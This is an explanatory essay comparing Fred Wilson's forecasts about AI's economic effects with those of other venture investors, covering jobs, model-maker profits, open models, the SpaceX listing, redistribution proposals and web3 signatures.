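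Model makers then grew at a pace that Wilson had not forecast. Aspiring for Intelligence's *10 Predictions for 2026* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $20 billion by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's at $8 billion to $9 billion. When Anthropic filed to list its shares, Tunguz's *Anthropic S-1 Analysis* reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. These figures don't account for the high cost of training models, and at the end of 2025 Anthropic didn't expect to break even until 2028.

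Some application companies did well too. At the end of 2025, Tunguz singled out the team behind the coding tool Cursor for its unprecedented efficiency. But like the bookkeeping startup above, an efficient team can still pay much of its revenue to the companies whose models it uses.

Cloud providers have also prospered, as Wilson expected in 2019. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tunguz's *Aftermarket Harnesses*, though not all of that revenue comes from AI.

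Wilson's argument depended on open models, and they have partly supported it. The strongest models are still closed, and the best open ones, most of them Chinese, are some months behind, but many tasks don't need the strongest model. In the same post, Tunguz noted that GPT-OSS, a year-old open model from OpenAI, was handling 36% as much traffic as Anthropic's far newer Opus 4.8 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. On the podcast 20VC, Wilson's partner Michael Mignano discussed the idea that 80% of companies' tasks don't need a frontier model. He also said that AI had moved past its infrastructure phase and was now about applications.

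Open models have therefore given application companies a cheaper option for routine work. But customers still pay Anthropic billions for harder work, so models are less interchangeable than the argument requires. Competition hasn't eliminated the profit in running models either. In *How Large is the AI Circle?*, Tunguz concluded from SpaceX's results and figures from DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of open models, that selling access to hosted models can be a healthy business at current prices.

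### SpaceX and the smart glasses

Two of Wilson's forecasts for 2026 also concern who will gain. He predicted that SpaceX's IPO would be the largest ever and mark the top of the stock market, and that a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20% from a peak, would follow by the end of the year. SpaceX listed on June 12, and the rest of the forecast could still come true by December 31.

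His reasoning has some support. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were expecting to raise more than $200 billion between them, and investors may sell other shares to buy theirs. *Databricks CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that Databricks, a data company, was staying private because its chief executive thought 2026 was "a terrible year to go public". Companies also like to sell shares when investors are enthusiastic, which is often late in a boom. But *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026) explained that they also sell shares when profits are growing well, and that growth can continue for some time after a big listing.

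SpaceX's flotation benefited a few venture firms more than the venture industry as a whole. Founders Fund had invested about $600 million in SpaceX over nearly twenty years. At the planned price of $135 a share, its stake of about 3% would be worth more than $50 billion, according to the Chinese report *如果SpaceX失败，这个基金就不存在了* (鲍 [Bao]). Much of that value comes from rockets and satellites rather than AI. Even so, investors quoted in *SpaceX is about to make history* (Gerut, 2026) agreed that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would reward only a small part of the venture industry. According to its headline, 80% of venture investors would get nothing from SpaceX. A firm like USV that did not invest in the giants has to hope that application companies become very large too.

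Wilson also predicted that smart glasses would reach "product market fit" in 2026, meaning that people would want them, and that a company other than Meta would make the pair that succeeded. He set no sales target, and one Newcomer host complained that the phrase leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The hosts thought Meta was the only company selling glasses at any scale and doubted that many startups could afford to compete in hardware. If they are right about the cost and Wilson's forecast comes true, the winner will probably be another incumbent.

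It is hard to know how seriously Wilson means such predictions. In AVC's *What Is Going To Happen In 2016* (2016), he wrote that some of his predictions for that year bordered on the ridiculous, and that this was "somewhat intentional".

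## How do Wilson's views compare with those of other venture investors?

On jobs, Wilson's view falls between that of Andreessen Horowitz, which expects AI to create at least as much work as it removes, and that of Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures, who expects it to make most jobs unnecessary. The investors disagree less about profits. Most of them think startups can make a lot of money from AI, which is unsurprising because they fund startups.

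### The lump-of-labor argument

In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, the a16z partner David George (2026) accuses people who predict permanent mass unemployment of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, which treats the amount of work as fixed, so that each task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people. George replies that when something useful gets cheaper, people buy more of it and spend what they save on other things, and both create work. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that automation would lead to a 15-hour week, but people found new things to want.

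George's main example is farming, which employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% in 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the workers moved into factories, stores, offices and hospitals. He says that after spreadsheets arrived, the country lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies have roughly half the staff they had in 2000, but their workers' average weekly pay has risen from 87% to 99% of the overall average.

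This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that there will be fewer jobs just because AI can do a task. As with the programmers who might write 100, 200 or 300 programs, much depends on how much more customers buy. The early evidence also supports George. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists studies George relies on, including an Atlanta Fed paper in which more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over three years. The main exception is a Stanford finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 16% in relative terms since ChatGPT's release. George accepts that some entry-level jobs have become harder to find, but says others have grown where AI assists workers.

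His history is less reassuring for individual workers. A bookkeeper who lost her job to a spreadsheet didn't necessarily become a financial analyst, and the better pay at travel agencies went to the people who stayed. Farming's share of employment also fell slowly, by about 31 percentage points over roughly a century, or about a third of a point a year. If AI displaced the same share of workers in ten years, they would have to move into new jobs ten times as fast.

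AI might also do the new work. A tractor couldn't take the factory job that a farmworker moved to, but an AI that can do most mental work could also do most of the new mental work people come up with. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes, expects that if AI reaches that level, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes from an economic model that wages would then converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If $5 of computing can do an hour of an analyst's work, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than $5 for that hour, however much analysis it wants. Wages could still be decent if computing power stayed scarce and expensive.

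George's employment figures also come from a time when AI could do much less. In May, Lichtenberg reported that the best systems had completed only about 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance work. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Earlier employment data can't show what systems this capable will do to jobs.

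### Investors who expect AI to take most of the work

In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), Khosla estimated that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs within 25 years. Khosla Ventures' 2025 slides, *AI Dystopia or Utopia*, moved the date to before 2030, at least for professions such as medicine, accounting and engineering. In March 2026 he told *Fortune* that from about 2030 AI would be capable of "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*). The two figures are easier to reconcile if he still meant 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, which is 64% of all work if the jobs are of similar size. He put American labor at $15 trillion of GDP and said most of it would go away.

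AI may be able to do a job long before it replaces the people doing it. In the 2024 essay, Khosla expected people to spend five to ten years supervising AI "interns" that doubled or tripled their productivity. This arrangement resembles what Wilson described in "The AI Assist". Khosla thinks this stage will end, and in Khosla Ventures' longer version of the essay, he wrote that AI would eventually eliminate most jobs that people do to support themselves.

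Khosla also counters George's argument about demand. American doctors earn $300 billion to $400 billion a year in total. If AI cut the cost of medical care by 90%, patients would have to use ten times as much to keep spending at the same level. Khosla expects them to use more preventive and mental healthcare, but cheaper orthopedic care won't lead them to break more bones, and a company won't order ten times as many audits. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some products is limited, since few households want a third car, but he finds it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking has reached its limit. They could both be right if cheap audits put accountants out of work and the savings pay for new kinds of research. To find work in that research, the accountants would need to be able to do it, and to do it better or more cheaply than AI.

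Khosla has a detailed plan for people who lose their income. In a June 2026 *Financial Times* article, reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), he proposed taxing capital gains like ordinary income after 2028, which he thinks could raise about $400 billion a year. After 2030 he would add a 20% tax on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers. The money would first compensate people whose jobs AI had affected, then refund federal income tax to about 75 million Americans earning under $75,000. He also expects AI to help 50 million Americans find work as "micro-entrepreneurs" by 2035. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when Musk predicted money wouldn't matter by 2036, Khosla added the condition "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Wilson made a similar point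 in 2020, predicting a political fight over the savings from automation, but he didn't propose tax rates.

Khosla's partner Ethan Choi expects a backlash sooner. In *A top VC predicts a robotics breakthrough and white-collar revolts over AI*, Business Insider asked him for his most "out-there, contrarian prediction" for 2026. He predicted that white-collar workers in certain countries would hold the first "dramatic anti-AI protests" to demand job security. Such protests would show that people fear losing their jobs, but the fear may come well before the job losses. Choi also thinks that engineers with AI tools are taking over some of the work of product managers, who decide what a software company should build. George, by contrast, cites figures showing more openings for product managers than at any time since 2022.

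Tomasz Tunguz, the investor whose revenue figures appeared earlier, predicted that in 2026 businesses would pay more for AI agents than for people for the first time. He seems to mean the price per task, not total spending, because he compares agents to Waymo rides, which cost 31% more than Uber rides on average. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and costs another $10 an hour to recruit, train and manage. An agent that does the same work for $35 an hour would cost more than the clerk's wage but still save the employer $5. Khosla expects expertise to become nearly free. In this example, though, most of the clerk's former wage goes to the agent's maker, and customers may see little of the saving.

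### The debate within USV

At Wilson's firm, USV, Albert Wenger has written the most about who would receive AI's gains. He published both pieces below on his blog, Continuations, and they are also on the firm's website.

The earlier one, Continuations' *Power and Progress (Book Review)* from 2023, discusses a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Wenger criticizes a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen for dismissing worries about AI with the lump-of-labor argument, which he calls an "overly facile position". Even if there is plenty of work, most people may gain nothing, because the gains from new technology depend on who has power. Wenger cites the book's example of medieval farming, where better methods paid for bigger cathedrals while the peasants suffered more than before. But he was disappointed that the book gave basic income only two of its more than 500 pages.

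In the later piece, "Modeling The AGI Economy", which USV carried in March 2026, Wenger argues that optimists and pessimists about AI's economic effects are describing different outcomes of the same system, and that policy will determine which one occurs. He thinks both competition and redistribution are necessary. Competition between companies would turn lower costs into lower prices, and redistribution would give people money to spend when their wages fell.

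Wenger tested this intuition with an economic model he built with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The model has ten groups of households, and the richer ones save more and so accumulate more capital. It redistributes income through a negative income tax, which takes a share of everyone's income and pays the proceeds back equally. With a 40% tax and an average income of $50,000, everyone would receive $20,000. Someone who earned $10,000 would end up with $26,000, and someone who earned $200,000 with $140,000. He describes four scenarios, all with a high level of automation.

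| Scenario | Competition | Redistribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dystopia | Two firms | None | Output soars, but the poorest tenth can buy less |
| Competition Only | 30 firms | None | Prices fall, but inequality keeps growing |
| Redistribution Only | Two firms | 40% negative income tax | Inequality falls, but prices stay high |
| AI Utopia | Competitive markets | Moderate negative income tax | Prices fall and the poorest tenth can buy more |

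Wenger warns that AI wrote all the model's code, that the code may contain bugs, and that the model isn't a forecasting tool. The model also largely assumes its conclusion, since its equations make two firms charge high prices. It is more useful for showing that competition and redistribution solve different problems. Wilson had no settled opinion on basic income when Wenger first wrote about it, and he hasn't taken a position as definite as his partner's.

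### Model makers against the "Rebel Alliance"

Competition would also reduce the profits investors hope for, including those of USV's own companies. Sequoia Capital's David Cahn paid more attention than Wilson to what might protect the model makers from competition. At the start of 2025 he named five "finalists" and identified an advantage for each: Google made its own chips, OpenAI had the best-known brand, Anthropic attracted researchers, xAI built data centers fastest, and Meta gave its models away. If he was right, models could differ in ways customers would pay for, even if their quality was similar.

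Cahn was optimistic about startups too, because they buy computing power and benefit when big technology companies build too many data centers and prices fall. He also expected doctors, lawyers and accountants to want different AI search engines, with specialized data and answers in the form they were used to. Such features could make a product hard to copy, which fills a gap in Wilson's argument about applications. Cahn was wrong to expect spending on data centers to stabilize in 2025. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion that year and were on track to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to *Tom's Hardware*. That could make computing cheaper for startups, but only if supply grows faster than demand.

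Wilson's colleagues go further than Sequoia. USV's *The Rebel Alliance* argues against what it calls the "Fat Models" thesis, that whoever controls the model can own everything built on it. 321 Converge's *the next big thing* dates the essay to June 2026 and attributes it to USV partner Nick Grossman. He expects specialized companies to supply the parts that AI agents need, such as memory, payments and tools for choosing the cheapest suitable model. An agent that recommends a medical treatment may need half a dozen systems, so those systems need open connections. Large customers also want to be able to change suppliers without rebuilding everything.

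Grossman supports this with history. The PC broke up IBM's integrated business, the web did the same to Microsoft's, and Android now runs on over 70% of the world's smartphones despite Apple's integrated system. But each change also produced new giants. Microsoft grew rich from the PC, and Google, which owns Android, is one of the companies Grossman now wants startups to challenge. Android's 70% is also a share of phones rather than profits.

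Khosla is at least as confident that newcomers will win. He told Fortune (2025) that large companies would disappear faster in the 2030s than ever before and that "somebody new" would reinvent their industries. This resembles Wilson's advice to replace an industry's way of working instead of automating it. But Khosla also expects most AI ventures to lose money and a few companies to make most of the profit. The record so far is mixed. Foundation Capital, another venture firm, reviewed its earlier forecasts in *Where AI is headed in 2026* and conceded that startups had not yet displaced incumbents and that Google had "roared back". Wilson's forecast that Apple and Google would overtake ChatGPT fits that outcome better than his colleagues' essay does.

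### The investors' own jobs and money

Andreessen said on a podcast, as Fortune reported, that when AI is doing everything else, venture capital "may be one of the last remaining fields that people are still doing", though he didn't want to be definitive. He said that much of the job is judging how founders behave under pressure and keeping them from falling apart. He allowed that AI might become better at picking investments, but said that relationships mattered more.

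Axios' *VC balances AI potential with avoiding its own extinction* calls the claim self-serving but not necessarily wrong. Venture firms already use AI for back-office work and to research companies, and they need fewer junior staff, who traditionally learned the business as apprentices. If AI eventually provides the human skills as well, pension funds and endowments may question the fees they pay venture firms.

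Wilson made a smaller claim when he turned down "ask Fred", because he spoke only about himself and didn't say that his profession was safer than others. Andreessen's remark is also hard to reconcile with George's essay for the same firm. George argues that people will keep finding new work, while Andreessen imagines a time when hardly any work is left.

Most of the firms' forecasts fit their investments. Lichtenberg notes that a16z has put billions into AI, from model makers to startups that use their models, and that public fear of job losses could lead to regulation and slow sales. Khosla has similar investments but predicts the job losses. He put $50 million into OpenAI when it was worth $1 billion, and USV now puts the company's value at close to $1 trillion. If AI can replace trillions of dollars of wages, his companies have more to sell. An AI investor has reason both to reassure workers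 and to tell employers they will need fewer of them, so we can't tell which forecast to believe from what an investor owns. One of Khosla's proposals, however, would cost him money, because venture investors make much of their wealth from capital gains.

USV's case for a modular stack fits its investments closely. The firm says it is "actively investing across this stack", and its holdings include Tasklet, the agent platform it uses, and Recall, which USV describes as an "intelligence layer" for groups of AI agents. Cahn ends his Sequoia essay by inviting AI founders to get in touch. Both firms benefit if founders believe there is still room for them. This shared interest doesn't weaken Grossman's point about customers wanting to switch suppliers, which readers can check by seeing whether customers switch.

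### Where Wilson fits

Wilson's most distinctive view is that AI and web3 are "two sides of the same coin". In "Sign Everything", he described signing his posts with a web3 wallet, which holds a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against his public address, but no one can forge it without the key. He expects web3 to become "the human place" to write and make art once machines have corrupted the older places.

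A signature shows who published something, but it can't show that a person made it, since Wilson could sign a post that ChatGPT had written. Signing doesn't require a blockchain either. Wilson himself wrote in 2019 that modern computer cryptography came of age in the 1970s, long before web3. AI may therefore create a large demand for signatures without making web3 companies rich.

Other investors with a stake in web3 also connect AI with crypto. Grossman includes cryptographic identity among the things agents will need, and a16z crypto's *AI just gave you superpowers* discusses crypto as a way to establish identity and trust. Wilson stands out more for how early and firmly he made the connection than for the idea itself.

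Khosla shares Wilson's emphasis on access. He looks forward to nearly free doctors and tutors for everyone, and in *This Billionaire Investor in OpenAI and Instacart Says AI Will Be Able* (Shibu, 2026), he praises a company he backs for giving ordinary people access to coding, marketing and design. But Khosla says plainly that expertise becomes cheap because AI replaces the experts, while Wilson treats access and replacement as competing "narratives" and says which he prefers.

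In "AI Art" and "The AI Assist", Wilson sounds most like George, who also expects AI to make workers more valuable. In his earlier posts on automation, he is closer to Khosla and Wenger because he asks what happens to people whose work is no longer needed. He hasn't said what share of jobs he expects to disappear, how quickly, or whether new ones will replace them, so it isn't clear which side he would take now. On profits, he mostly agrees with his USV colleagues, though he gives the largest incumbents more credit than they do. He hasn't addressed the advantages that Cahn saw in the model makers, or said how much of the profit he expects them to keep.
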